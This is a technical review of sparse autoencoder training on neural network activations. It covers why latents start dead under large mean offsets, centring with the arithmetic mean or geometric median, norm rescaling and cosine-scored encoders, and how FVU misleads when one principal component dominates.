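The formula predicts too many dead latents when the signal has heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a normal distribution. Among 100,000 normally distributed values, the largest is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal was measured along each of 5,000 random directions, and the median was 8.0 standard deviations. A latent with a shift of −6 would be dead if the signal were normal, but in this layer it fires occasionally.

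In some layers of ESM3 and of a related model, ESM2-650M, the share of latents dead by ReLU was 5–15% below the formula's prediction. Simon and colleagues could use a layer's kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, to tell whether it would deviate from the prediction. Layers with almost no excess kurtosis matched the prediction to within 1%.

Heavy tails probably explain only part of the gap for ESM3 under TopK. Raising C from 4.26 to 8 lowers the prediction at γ = 8 from 97% to 92%, still well above 83%. The latents that heavy tails keep alive may also be of little use at first, because a latent counts as alive if it fires just once in 100,000 tokens, or about once every 24 batches of 4,096.

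### Why training repairs this slowly

A dead latent adds nothing to the output, so its weights receive no gradient from the reconstruction loss. It can revive only if other parameters change. Simon and colleagues studied this mainly on synthetic data, where they could set γ and freeze individual parts of the SAE.

At γ = 20, latents that were dead by TopK revived within about 200,000 steps, even when the shared bias b was frozen. The latents best aligned with μ fire on every token and first grow stronger until they reproduce the mean. Their activations then shrink, so other latents need less activation to enter the top k.

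The same decline pushes some active latents below zero, making them dead by ReLU. Simon and colleagues call this collateral death. It is negligible at γ = 8, but at γ = 20 one latent dies this way for every two that stop being dead by TopK. At γ = 30 and above, the two numbers are about equal, so the total number of dead latents hardly changes. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of latents dead by TopK fell by 79 percentage points while the share dead by ReLU rose by 76.

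Latents that are dead by ReLU can revive only if b moves towards μ. Once b has covered a fraction c of the distance, the remaining shift is (1 − c) wᵢ · μ, so a latent still at its initial weights has an offset ratio of (1 − c)γ. At γ = 30, the formula gives 44% dead by ReLU at the start, 39% when b is halfway to μ and 8% when it has covered 90% of the distance, so most of the decrease comes near the end.

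In the synthetic runs, b often didn't reach μ. With γ at 5 or below, it reached about 99% of μ within 200,000 steps. At γ = 20 it reached about 90% after two million steps, and at γ = 30 and above only 50–70%. In the runs with γ of at least 30, 75–90% of latents were still dead at the end.

The bias approaches μ slowly for two reasons. First, the encoder multiplies its weights by the input, so when the offset is large, a tiny change in a weight has a large effect. The bias isn't multiplied by the input, so it has to move all the way to μ itself. Second, the other latents learn to reproduce μ within about 100,000 steps, which removes most of the error that would otherwise move the bias towards μ. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights at γ = 20, the bias reached 99% of μ in about 120,000 steps, compared with only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

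Recovery therefore depends on the absolute size of the mean, while the initial death rate depends on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and started with about 98% of latents dead. The norm of the mean is about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in the ESM3 layer. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for the ESM3 layer.

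The distance alone can make learning the bias impractical. Adam, the usual optimiser for SAEs, moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step when the gradient keeps the same sign. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest Simon and colleagues tried, 100,000 steps can move a coordinate of b by about 100. In three real models with large offsets, including AlphaFold3, the bias covered less than 0.3% of the distance after 100,000 steps.

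### What AuxK can and cannot repair

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) introduced AuxK, an auxiliary loss for dead latents. AuxK uses the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, to compute a reconstruction ê of the error e = x − x̂ left by the active latents. It then adds ‖e − ê‖², usually multiplied by 1/32, to the training loss. This gives dead latents a gradient and increases compute by about 10%.

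In Simon and colleagues' version, AuxK applies ReLU before reconstructing the error, so a latent with a negative pre-activation on every token still gets no gradient. AuxK also did not make the bias learn noticeably faster. It mostly prevented collateral deaths. Latents that were dead because TopK excluded them received a gradient from AuxK, which kept their pre-activations above zero while the threshold for entering the top k fell.

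This made a large difference for γ between about 10 and 20, where collateral deaths cause much of the lasting damage. Above 30 it made little difference, because most of the latents dead by ReLU had been dead from the start. Results on real models are consistent with this. In layer 24 of ESM3, AuxK reduced the share of dead latents at the end of training from about 75% to 25%, but in the worst models more than 75% remained dead.

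AuxK is still useful when latents die for reasons unrelated to the offset. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they trained large SAEs on GPT-2 without countermeasures, even though GPT-2 has a small offset and their standard recipe already started the bias at a robust estimate of the centre. They reduced the number of dead latents mostly by using AuxK and starting each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder direction. With both, only 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4.

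### What centring gains

Centring removes the shift at the start instead of leaving it to training. It reduced the initial death rate from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3, and from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3. When Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on a middle layer of each of their main models, centring eliminated the deaths caused by the offset in every model. In Evo1, a genomic model, many latents stayed dead because nearly all the variance lies in a few directions, and centring doesn't change that.

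Centring made little difference in GPT-2 and Pythia, although some latents in these models can start dead without it. In layer 11 of GPT-2, 33% of latents started dead without centring and none did with it. Simon and colleagues could still train SAEs without dead latents on all their language models, because training can repair the damage from a small offset.

Additional live latents matter only if they are useful. The true directions are known in synthetic data, so Simon and colleagues matched each one to the most similar decoder direction and averaged the cosine similarities. At γ = 40, the average was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. Centring also reduced the reconstruction error about tenfold.

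For layer 24 of ESM3, they counted how many of 187 biological concepts at least one latent could identify with an F1 score above 0.7. (F1 combines the share of a concept's occurrences found with the share of detections that are correct.)

| Latents in the SAE | Concepts without centring | Concepts with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred SAE with 2,048 latents thus captured more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. The number of live latents alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The largest uncentred SAE had about 1,400 live latents, not far short of 2,048, and each doubling of the uncentred dictionary added only four to eight concepts. So the centred latents also seem to match the concepts better. However, the comparison covers only one layer of one model with a very high latent death rate, so it is weak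 evidence about language models with small offsets.

Simon and colleagues also scored each latent by how similar its top-activating inputs were, as measured by a separate model. On ESM3, the centred SAE had twice as many latents scoring above 0.5 as the uncentred SAE of the same dictionary size. On DINOv3, almost no latents in the uncentred SAE had a meaningful score, while most latents in the centred SAE scored above zero.

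Centring also helps other SAE designs. With JumpReLU, it reduced dead latents from 63% to zero in DINOv2-L and from 68% to zero in Stable Diffusion 3.5. It also eliminated them in AlphaFold3 and Evo1, but those SAEs missed their sparsity target by a wide margin, using more than 640 latents per token instead of 64.

Latents in a centred SAE can still die during training for other reasons. With a strong L1 penalty, about 80% of the latents in a centred SAE trained on Stable Diffusion 3.5 died, even though none were dead at the start. Very high learning rates can have a similar effect.

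### Runtime subtraction and bias initialisation

There are two common ways to centre activations. One subtracts μ from every activation before it enters the SAE and adds it back to the output. The other initialises the shared bias b to μ and leaves it trainable. Both give the same function at initialisation. Simon and colleagues prefer the bias because it requires no extra computation when the SAE runs.

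A mean subtracted at runtime is part of the SAE, so anyone who uses the SAE needs the same vector. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) computed the mean on the training images and reused it for validation, testing and interventions. Sharma centred the activations so that the latents would describe variation around the average activation instead of a shared offset, but the paper does not compare the result with an uncentred SAE.

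Bias initialisation works only if the encoder subtracts b. Some designs have an output bias but feed x directly to the encoder. Setting the output bias to μ then helps the reconstruction, but every latent keeps its shift. Setting each latent's encoder bias to −wᵢ · μ would cancel the shift at the start, but if training changed wᵢ by Δ, a shift of Δ · μ would appear until the encoder bias adjusted. Subtracting μ from the input avoids this because the encoder weights never multiply the offset.

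### Arithmetic mean or geometric median

So far μ has been the arithmetic mean, but massive activations can pull this mean away from ordinary tokens. In the running example, subtracting it moves every ordinary token from 0 to −30 along v.

This offset is too small to kill latents. The ordinary tokens have a spread of about 60, so their offset ratio is 30/60 = 0.5 and C/γ is 8.5. Both formulas then give death rates near zero. An offset three times the spread would be 180, which would require spikes of size 18,000 or spikes on 6% of tokens. At that ratio, the TopK formula gives a death rate of 84%.

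Simon and colleagues found real models where this goes badly wrong. They compared the arithmetic mean with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. Because it doesn't square the distances, a spike pulls on the geometric median no harder than an ordinary token does. The two estimates agreed closely in 15 of the 19 models. In the other four, a few tokens with extreme norms made the arithmetic mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median, and in three of them it also pointed in a clearly different direction. These are the initial death rates in the layer of each model where the choice mattered most:

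| Model and layer | No centring | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four, subtracting the arithmetic mean was worse than not centring. By the TopK formula, the 91.7% in DINOv3-B corresponds to a γ of about 4, so the spikes probably left ordinary tokens with an offset about four times their spread.

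In the running example, subtracting the geometric median leaves ordinary tokens with an offset of about 0.6 instead of 30. At the geometric median, the unit vectors pointing towards the tokens average to zero. The spikes are 1% of the tokens, so they contribute 0.01 along v. If the median is a distance a along v, each ordinary token contributes about a/60 in the opposite direction. These contributions cancel when 0.99 × a/60 = 0.01, which gives a ≈ 0.6.

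The geometric median also needs little data. Simon and colleagues computed it from 500 tokens, using an algorithm that repeatedly takes a weighted average in which distant tokens count less. A sample of that size from the running example would contain about five spikes, and each one would move the arithmetic mean by 6 along v. The mean would be 18v with three spikes and 48v with eight, while the geometric median would barely move.

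Subtracting the arithmetic mean may also do harm in Qwen-2.5-7B. PC1 accounts for about 95% of its ordinary tokens' squared distance from the mean. If these tokens share most of their displacement along PC1, the shared offset is about four times their remaining spread, similar to the estimate for DINOv3-B. Computing the mean after filtering should work about as well as the geometric median, since Simon and colleagues found that trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme values, gave nearly identical results in the affected models.

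### How the practice developed

SAE researchers were centring activations before they could clearly explain why it mattered. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer language model, subtracting a bias before the encoder and adding the same bias back after the decoder. They reported that the bias terms were quite important in toy models. Later papers disagree about the starting value of this bias. Simon and colleagues describe it as the mean, while Gao and colleagues say they followed Bricken and colleagues in using the geometric median. Bricken and colleagues also revived dead latents during training by resetting their encoder weights to match inputs the SAE reconstructed poorly.

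Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) dropped the subtraction. In the April recipe, the encoder received x directly and both biases started at zero. Less than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, so Anthropic stopped resetting them. Small offsets in the models could explain why so few latents were dead, but the update does not report their size, and Anthropic had not tested every change separately. The recipe also divided all activations by one constant. This leaves γ unchanged, because it scales the mean and the spread equally, but it can reduce how far a bias has to move during training.

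Gao and colleagues kept the subtraction and initialized the bias to the geometric median. They noted that the bias's learning rate should in theory grow with the norm of the data, but that a wide range of rates worked in practice. Their inputs all had unit norm, so the bias never had to change much.

Their preprocessing also subtracts a mean, but they compute it separately for each token by averaging its coordinates, then subtract it from all of them. This barely changes an offset concentrated in a few coordinates. If one of 768 coordinates is 1,000 and the others are near zero, the average is 1.3 and the large coordinate only falls to 998.7.

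In January, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) returned to the problem with a new way to initialise the encoder biases. The encoder still received uncentred activations, but Anthropic used a sample of data to set each latent's initial bias so that the latent fired on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, where m is the number of latents. With a million latents, this is 1% of inputs. Setting each bias separately compensates for the shift wᵢ · μ without computing μ. Anthropic considered this initialisation important for avoiding dead latents, although the update reports no comparison without it.

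The same recipe included a small penalty on latents that don't fire, which Anthropic found extremely helpful against dead latents. The penalty gives every inactive latent a gradient, so unlike AuxK it can also update latents whose pre-activations are negative on every token.

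## Rescaling activation norms

Centring moves activations to the origin but doesn't change how spread out they are. In Gemma 2, norms vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and between parts of a layer, according to Lieberum and colleagues. They also vary within a layer, most of all between spikes and ordinary tokens. Researchers use the word "normalisation" for three different operations on these norms:

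| Operation | What the SAE's input lacks | How to get back to the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| Divide all activations in a layer by one number | Nothing | Multiply by that number, or fold it into the SAE's parameters |
| Divide each token's activation by its own norm | The token's norm | Multiply by the norm saved for that token |
| Read activations after one of the model's normalisation layers | The norm, and any coordinate with a learned gain near zero | Usually no return: the reconstruction replaces the normalisation layer's output |

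### One number per layer

Lieberum and colleagues divided each layer's activations by a constant that made their mean squared norm 1. Anthropic's 2024 recipe instead made the mean norm √d. Both are easy to undo. If s is the constant, the SAE computes its pre-activations from x/s, and multiplying them by s gives

s [ W_enc (x/s − b) + b_enc ] = W_enc (x − s b) + s b_enc

A researcher can therefore multiply both biases by s, leave the weight matrices alone and run the SAE on raw activations. Every latent's activation and the reconstruction become s times larger. TopK still selects the same latents, and JumpReLU does too if its thresholds are also multiplied by s. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled their trained parameters so that Gemma Scope users don't have to normalise activations.

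A constant scale leaves angles and ratios of norms unchanged, so a spike still has fifty times the norm of an ordinary token. It also leaves FVU unchanged, because the squared error and the variance are both divided by s². What changes is the balance between the error and a sparsity penalty. With x̂ and z in raw units, the loss on scaled activations is

‖x/s − x̂/s‖² + λ Σ zᵢ/s = (1/s²) ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λs Σ zᵢ )

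Training on scaled activations with a coefficient λ is therefore like training on raw activations with a coefficient λs. The main reason for scaling is that each layer would otherwise need its own λ.

Spikes can upset this balance. In the running example, the root-mean-square norm is 306, so dividing by it gives ordinary tokens a norm of about 0.2. Without the spikes, the root-mean-square norm would be 60, and dividing by it would give ordinary tokens a norm of about 1. The same λ therefore acts like 306λ instead of 60λ, which makes the L1 penalty about five times stronger relative to the error.

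For example, suppose a token has a component of 18 along one latent's direction and no other latent is active. Minimising (18 − z)² + λsz gives z = 18 − λs/2. With λ = 0.1, the latent's activation is 15 if s is 60, but only 2.7 if s is 306. When s is 306, any component below 15.3 gives an activation of zero. Gao and colleagues list this shrinkage among their reasons for replacing the L1 penalty with TopK.

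Gemma Scope's penalty is proportional to the number of active latents, not to their activations. This number doesn't change with s, so the equivalent coefficient on raw activations is λs². The spikes in the running example would therefore make the penalty 26 times stronger. Gemma Scope probably avoided this problem by excluding BOS tokens, since Gemma-2-2B's spikes seem to occur only on those tokens.

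The scale also affects how JumpReLU thresholds learn. The function jumps at its threshold, which leaves the threshold without a useful gradient. Training therefore estimates a gradient from pre-activations close to the threshold, and the bandwidth sets how close they must be. Lieberum and colleagues found that a bandwidth of 0.001 worked well across layers once the mean squared norm was 1. Larger values gave sparse SAEs with worse reconstructions, while smaller ones could stop the thresholds from training. If spikes raise the mean norm so much that rescaling shrinks ordinary tokens fivefold, a bandwidth of 0.001 is in effect five times too large for those tokens.

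Using the mean norm makes the scale less sensitive to spikes. In the running example, the mean norm is about 89, so the L1 penalty would be only 1.5 times too strong. An L1 coefficient chosen for unit-norm data doesn't carry over to data with norm √d, where it is √d times weaker, or 28 times weaker in GPT-2.

A constant offset inflates the scale, as spikes do. With an offset ratio of 15, as in AlphaFold3, the root-mean-square norm is 15 times the spread, so rescaling shrinks the part of the activation that varies between tokens to about a fifteenth of its intended size. It is therefore best to drop extreme tokens and centre the rest before computing s. How s is computed matters less for TopK, which has no sparsity penalty to balance.

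### One number per token

Per-token rescaling treats long and short activations alike. After subtracting the average of a token's coordinates, m, Gao and colleagues divide the result by its norm, r, and they compute reconstruction errors on these unit vectors as well. To return to the original activation, one has to save both numbers for every token and compute

x̂ = r · SAE(x̃) + m

where x̃ is the rescaled vector and m is added to every coordinate. Because r differs between tokens, it can't be folded into the weights. The SAE explains only the direction of the activation, while the norm bypasses it.

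This also affects steering, because adding 0.5 times a latent's direction to the rescaled vector moves an ordinary token's activation in the running example by 30 and a spike's by 1,500.

Rescaling also reweights the loss, because it divides each token's squared error by its squared norm:

‖x̃ − SAE(x̃)‖² = ‖x − x̂‖² / r²

In the running example, the spikes produce 96% of an untrained SAE's loss on the raw activations. After rescaling, every token starts with a loss of about 1, so the spikes produce 1% of the loss. The share of variance along their direction v also falls from 96% to about 1%. An L1 penalty now shrinks long and short activations by the same proportion.

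The disadvantage is that training does little to correct errors on spikes. A 2% error in a spike's length adds only 0.0004 to the rescaled loss, but it becomes an error of 60 when the original norm is restored.

Delisle and Tan tested per-token rescaling on activations that they had already centred. Their unit-norm version only divides by the norm, while their coordinate normalisation first subtracts the average of the coordinates. They restored the saved numbers before measuring anything. Each cell below gives the content FVU, followed by the model's loss in nats with the SAE spliced in:

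| Model | Standard | Unit norm | Coordinate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.137 / 4.11 | 0.138 / 4.13 | 0.138 / 4.13 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.221 / 3.20 | 0.222 / 3.19 | 0.222 / 3.20 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.323 / 2.50 | Not tested | 0.474 / 2.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.198 / 3.04 | Not tested | 0.195 / 3.04 |

Rescaling made almost no difference in three of the models, even though it supplied one or two exact numbers per token in addition to the 64 latents. In Qwen, it raised the content FVU by 47% and the loss by 0.15 nats.

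The reweighting may explain the result for Qwen. In that model, unlike in GPT-2, large-norm tokens accounted for much of the standard SAE's error outside PC1. Rescaling gives these tokens much less weight in training, but their errors count in full once the norms are restored. Checking this explanation would require the rescaled SAE's error on ordinary tokens alone, which Delisle and Tan don't report.

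Per-token rescaling can't replace centring, because it doesn't change which latents rank highest on a given token. Latents that start dead because of an offset therefore still start dead. Simon and colleagues tried LayerNorm with √d rescaling, which is Gao and colleagues' preprocessing with a norm of √d instead of 1. On synthetic data with an offset ratio of 40, many latents stayed dead and the SAE recovered fewer of the true directions. With centring, fewer than 6% of latents were dead on the same data, across learning rates that differed by a factor of 100.

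In layer 24 of ESM3, LayerNorm reduced the share of latents that were dead at the end of training from about 75% to about 20%. But the resulting SAE captured fewer biological concepts than one trained without any preprocessing, so the extra live latents were evidently not very useful.

The reduction in deaths probably has little to do with reweighting, because ESM3's tokens already have similar norms. The smaller overall scale is a more likely cause. The mean activation in layer 9 of ESM3 has a norm of about 500, whereas rescaling to norm √d gives vectors a norm of at most 64 in models with up to 4,096 coordinates. The bias then has a much shorter distance to cover, and dividing all activations by one constant should help about as much. Simon and colleagues leave open how LayerNorm affects training in models whose token norms vary widely.

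### Whether later layers use the norm

Discarding the norm would do little harm if it had little effect on later layers. When a model normalises each block's input, two activations that differ only in norm become nearly identical. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) swapped either the directions or the norms of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping norms, measured by KL divergence.

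The norm still has an indirect effect, because each block adds its output to the unnormalised vector, and an output of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. Adding a vector of norm 10 at a right angle turns an ordinary token's vector of norm 60 by about 9.5 degrees and a spike of norm 3,000 by 0.2 degrees. Random swaps may also provide little evidence about spikes, since only about 2% of random pairs in the running example would include one.

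Naihin and Stambler argue that encoders should score latents mostly by direction. A standard encoder uses a dot product, which grows with the input's norm. This is a particular problem with BatchTopK because all the tokens in a batch compete for the same slots.

Suppose an untrained BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and a k of 64 receives 4,096 activations from the running example, with 768 coordinates each. It keeps the 262,144 largest pre-activations in the batch, an average of 64 per activation. Each of the 41 spikes has positive pre-activations on about half the latents, typically around 100 in size, compared with about 2 for ordinary tokens. The spikes therefore have about 1.3 million large pre-activations, more than the SAE can keep, so no ordinary token activates any latent. With 3,072 latents, the spikes would still account for about 23% of the pre-activations kept.

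The cosine-scored SAE replaces the dot product with

sᵢ(x) = e^c ‖x − b‖^a cos(x − b, wᵢ) + b_enc,i

where a and c are learned. With a = 0, the score depends only on direction, and with a = 1 it is a dot product again, up to a constant factor. At a = 0.26, a spike with fifty times the norm of an ordinary token scores only 2.8 times as high for the same cosine. Unlike per-token rescaling, this method leaves the loss in raw units, and the decoder must still reproduce the full length of the activation. When Naihin and Stambler fixed a at zero, training collapsed, presumably because the latent activations no longer carried enough information about length.

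Their main experiment used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens. They compared a standard BatchTopK SAE with two cosine-scored SAEs, one with a single exponent shared by all latents and one with a separate exponent for each latent. All three had an FVU of about 0.23, and a language model judged about 20% of the latents in each to be interpretable.

The difference appeared in sparse probing, which measures how well the single best latent predicts a label, such as the language of a text. Averaged over eight tasks, accuracy was 66.7% for the standard SAE, 80.8% with a shared exponent and 81.3% with separate ones. The shared exponent settled at about 0.26, while the separate exponents averaged 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

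Some of the standard SAE's latents seem to respond mainly to norm. Its latents without a counterpart in the cosine-scored SAE fired 22 times as often on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms as on the quarter with the smallest. The ratio was 4.7 for the cosine-scored SAE's latents without a counterpart in the standard SAE.

Cosine scoring also improved accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points with ordinary TopK, where each token has its own slots, so competition between tokens can't be the whole explanation. Within one token, the input's norm multiplies every dot product equally, but the lengths of the encoder rows may also matter, since a longer row gives its latent an advantage on every token. The cosine encoder keeps all rows at unit length. Without this constraint, 93% of latents died in a test on layer 27.

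Naihin and Stambler also report that the standard SAE reconstructed the quarter of tokens with the largest norms very poorly. Its reconstructions had 9.5 times the norm of the inputs, and its FVU was 185, compared with 0.67 and 0.75 for the cosine-scored SAEs. An overall FVU of 0.23 is hard to reconcile with errors this large on a quarter of the tokens, so the two figures were probably computed over different tokens or with different weights. Whether the SAEs reconstruct equally well therefore depends on which tokens are compared.

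Reweighting the loss to equalise gradients across activation norms barely narrowed the gap in probing accuracy. This suggests that how an encoder scores latents matters more than how much weight each token has in the loss. Delisle and Tan's rescaling changed both, but they compared only reconstruction, where cosine scoring made little overall difference either. Their results therefore don't rule out that rescaling improves the latents themselves.

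Cosine scoring also helped in other layers of Qwen3-8B and in Gemma-2-2B. It did not help in deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, and the standard SAE was 3.5 points better at detecting sentiment. Naihin and Stambler suggest that the norm carries useful information in these cases, which is a reason to let training choose the exponent. They recommend making cosine scoring the default, but one workshop paper is perhaps not yet enough evidence for that.

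### Reading after a normalisation layer

A researcher can also train the SAE on the output of one of the studied model's normalisation layers, which already rescale the activation vector. After rescaling, these layers multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a bias.

An SAE trained on this output usually describes the input to one block, not the residual stream. Splicing in its reconstruction changes what that block receives, but the residual stream still carries the original activation past the block. Recovering the residual stream from the reconstruction would require the saved norm and dividing by each gain. This division greatly magnifies errors where the gain is close to zero.

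OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes a case where this method worked. Bird-MAE is a transformer for birdsong recordings, and about 80% of the latents in TopK SAEs trained on it were dead from the start. To find out why, the group collected 300,000 activations from layer 14 of 24 and compared their histogram with one from DINOv3, a vision model on which they had trained SAEs without trouble.

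All the unusual values came from coordinate 296 of 1,024. It ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625, while the others mostly stayed between −10 and 10. Its value was normal before the first transformer block and about 2,200 after it. The group traced the increase to the block's feed-forward part, whose output weights for that coordinate were abnormally large.

This is a constant offset, and the reported range puts the offset ratio above about 3. For 8,192 latents and k = 64, Simon and colleagues' formula then predicts that at least 84% of the latents start dead, which is close to what the group saw.

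SAE training worked normally once the group recorded activations after the LayerNorm that precedes each feed-forward block. The group says that LayerNorm's learned gain for coordinate 296 is near zero, but the page doesn't show the measurements.

The group doesn't report trying to subtract the mean. That would also have removed the offset, but coordinate 296 would still have varied over a range of about 2,000, a hundred times the range of a typical coordinate, and could have accounted for most of the remaining variance. The near-zero gain removes both the offset and this variation.

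Coordinate 296 still affects the other coordinates after LayerNorm, because it dominates the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by. LayerNorm shrinks the other coordinates about 1.8 times as much on a token where coordinate 296 is 4,625 as on one where it is 2,550.

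## What the reconstruction score measures when one direction dominates

FVU divides an SAE's squared error by the variance of the activations used in the test, so anything that inflates this variance improves the score. In most of the language models that Delisle and Tan measured, more than 90% of the variance lies along PC1, which an SAE can reconstruct almost perfectly. The score is then a poor measure of how well the SAE reconstructs the rest of the activation.

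### Splitting the error along PC1

Let e = x − x̂ be the error on one token. It has a part along PC1, e_PC1, and a part at right angles to it, e_rest. Because the two parts are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up to ‖e‖². The variance splits in the same way. If V is the total variance, w1·V lies along PC1 and (1 − w1)·V lies outside it. Each part has its own FVU:

FVU_PC1 = E‖e_PC1‖² / (w1·V)

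FVU_content = E‖e_rest‖² / ((1 − w1)·V)

Solving for the two errors, adding them and dividing by V gives

FVU_total = w1·FVU_PC1 + (1 − w1)·FVU_content

This identity holds for any SAE. If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the first term is close to zero and

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w1)

In the running example, the total variance is 92,664, of which 3,564 lies outside PC1. An SAE with a content FVU of 0.15 has a mean squared error of 535 outside PC1, so its total FVU is 535/92,664, or about 0.006. The total score understates the content error by a factor of 26. A 2% error in the length of every spike would add only 36 to the mean squared error. An SAE that reproduced PC1 exactly and nothing else would still explain 96% of the variance.

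Delisle and Tan found that errors along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error in their own SAEs, and the approximation held to within 0.2%. These are their results for six of the nine models they scored:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
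| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the content variance unexplained. Reproducing PC1 alone would explain 99.89% of the total, so nearly everything the SAEs learned about the text shows up in the last 0.07 percentage points. Among the nine models, Qwen ranked first by total FVU and last by content FVU, while Pythia-70M ranked seventh by total FVU and first by content FVU.

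The Qwen SAEs learned more than their content FVU of 0.33 might suggest. Delisle and Tan compared them with principal component analysis, using the 64 components outside PC1 with the largest coefficients for each token. This left 47% of Qwen's content variance unexplained, compared with 32% for an SAE on the same tokens. In GPT-2, principal component analysis left 36% unexplained and the SAE left 14%.

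### Choosing the denominator

Some researchers might divide the error by the mean squared norm of the raw activations instead of the variance. The two denominators differ by the squared length of the mean:

E‖x‖² = ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖² = (1 + γ²)‖σ‖²

Dividing by the squared norm therefore makes the score 1 + γ² times lower. This hardly matters in the running example, where the squared norm is 93,564 and the variance is 92,664. With an offset ratio of 15, as in AlphaFold3, the factor is 226, and an SAE that always outputs the mean would appear to explain 99.6% of the activations. Gao et al. and Lieberum et al. instead divide by the error of always predicting the mean. A constant offset then no longer lowers the score, but massive activations still can, because they raise the variance.

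The total FVU also depends on which tokens the mean is computed over. On tokens below the norm cutoff, Delisle and Tan's standard GPT-2 SAE had a total FVU of 0.094 and a content FVU of 0.136. The two probably differ because the mean still included the spikes, so the ordinary tokens were displaced from it along PC1. In the running example, this displacement gives a total FVU of 0.12 when the content FVU is 0.15, even though the test tokens include no spikes.

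The gap is much larger in Qwen-2.5-7B, where total FVU below the cutoff was 0.0135 and content FVU was 0.278. The advice to compute the mean after filtering therefore applies to evaluation as well as training.

Per-token normalisation also changes the denominator of FVU. Delisle and Tan scored one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries on both the original and the normalised activations. Gao and colleagues had trained the dictionary on normalised activations. Content FVU was 10.9 times total FVU on the original activations and 1.03 times on the normalised ones. If PC1 is well reconstructed in both cases, these ratios imply that it holds about 91% of the variance in the original activations and 3% in the normalised ones.

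In the running example, normalising the vectors makes every token count equally, so an SAE with a content FVU of 0.15 has a total FVU of about 0.15 instead of 0.006. Both totals are correct, but a reader who compared them would conclude that one SAE was 26 times better than the other.

### Scoring tokens the SAE never saw

Qwen-Scope's SAEs trained without extreme-norm activations. Delisle and Tan scored six of them, all for Qwen3-8B, on all tokens and then without those above ten times the median norm:

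| Layer and k | Total FVU, all tokens | Total FVU, filtered | Content FVU, all tokens | Content FVU, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, k = 50 | 1.02 | 0.24 | 178 | 0.25 |
| Layer 7, k = 100 | 1.10 | 0.21 | 243 | 0.21 |
| Layer 18, k = 50 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Layer 30, k = 50 | 0.074 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Filtering lowered total FVU to a quarter of its original value in layer 7, raised it by almost half in layer 18 and nearly quadrupled it in layer 30. Filtering can lower or raise FVU because the spikes add to both the error and the variance. In layer 7, the SAE reconstructs the spikes so badly that their error raises FVU more than their variance lowers it. In layer 30, it reconstructs them well enough that their variance lowers total FVU and hides the error on everything else.

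The choice of tokens can reverse a comparison between SAEs. In layer 7, the SAE with 100 active latents scores worse than the one with 50 when all tokens are counted, but better on the tokens it was built for.

The identity still holds at layer 7, but the shortcut 1/(1 − w1) fails because it requires an SAE that reconstructs PC1 well. PC1 holds 99.71% of the variance there, so the shortcut gives a content FVU about 345 times total FVU. The measured ratio for k = 50 is 175, because about half of the error lies along PC1.

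A content FVU of 178 is also a poor measure of how well the SAE describes text. Projecting out PC1 removes one direction but keeps every token, so large errors on a few tokens can still dominate the remaining error. An SAE trained on filtered tokens should be reported with its score on filtered tokens and a description of what happens to the excluded tokens when it runs inside the model.

### Comparing released dictionaries

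Delisle and Tan scored other released SAEs on Wikipedia text, mostly in contexts of 128 tokens. The scores for the Gemma and Llama suites appear to exclude the same special tokens that were excluded from training.

| SAEs | Studied model | Median ratio of content to total FVU | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.02 | 1.02–1.06 |
| OpenAI, normalised space | GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
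| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 1.05 | 1.04–1.56 |
| Pythia | Pythia-160M | 1.49 | 1.46–8.07, depending on context |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B | 2.1 | 1.35–2.20 |
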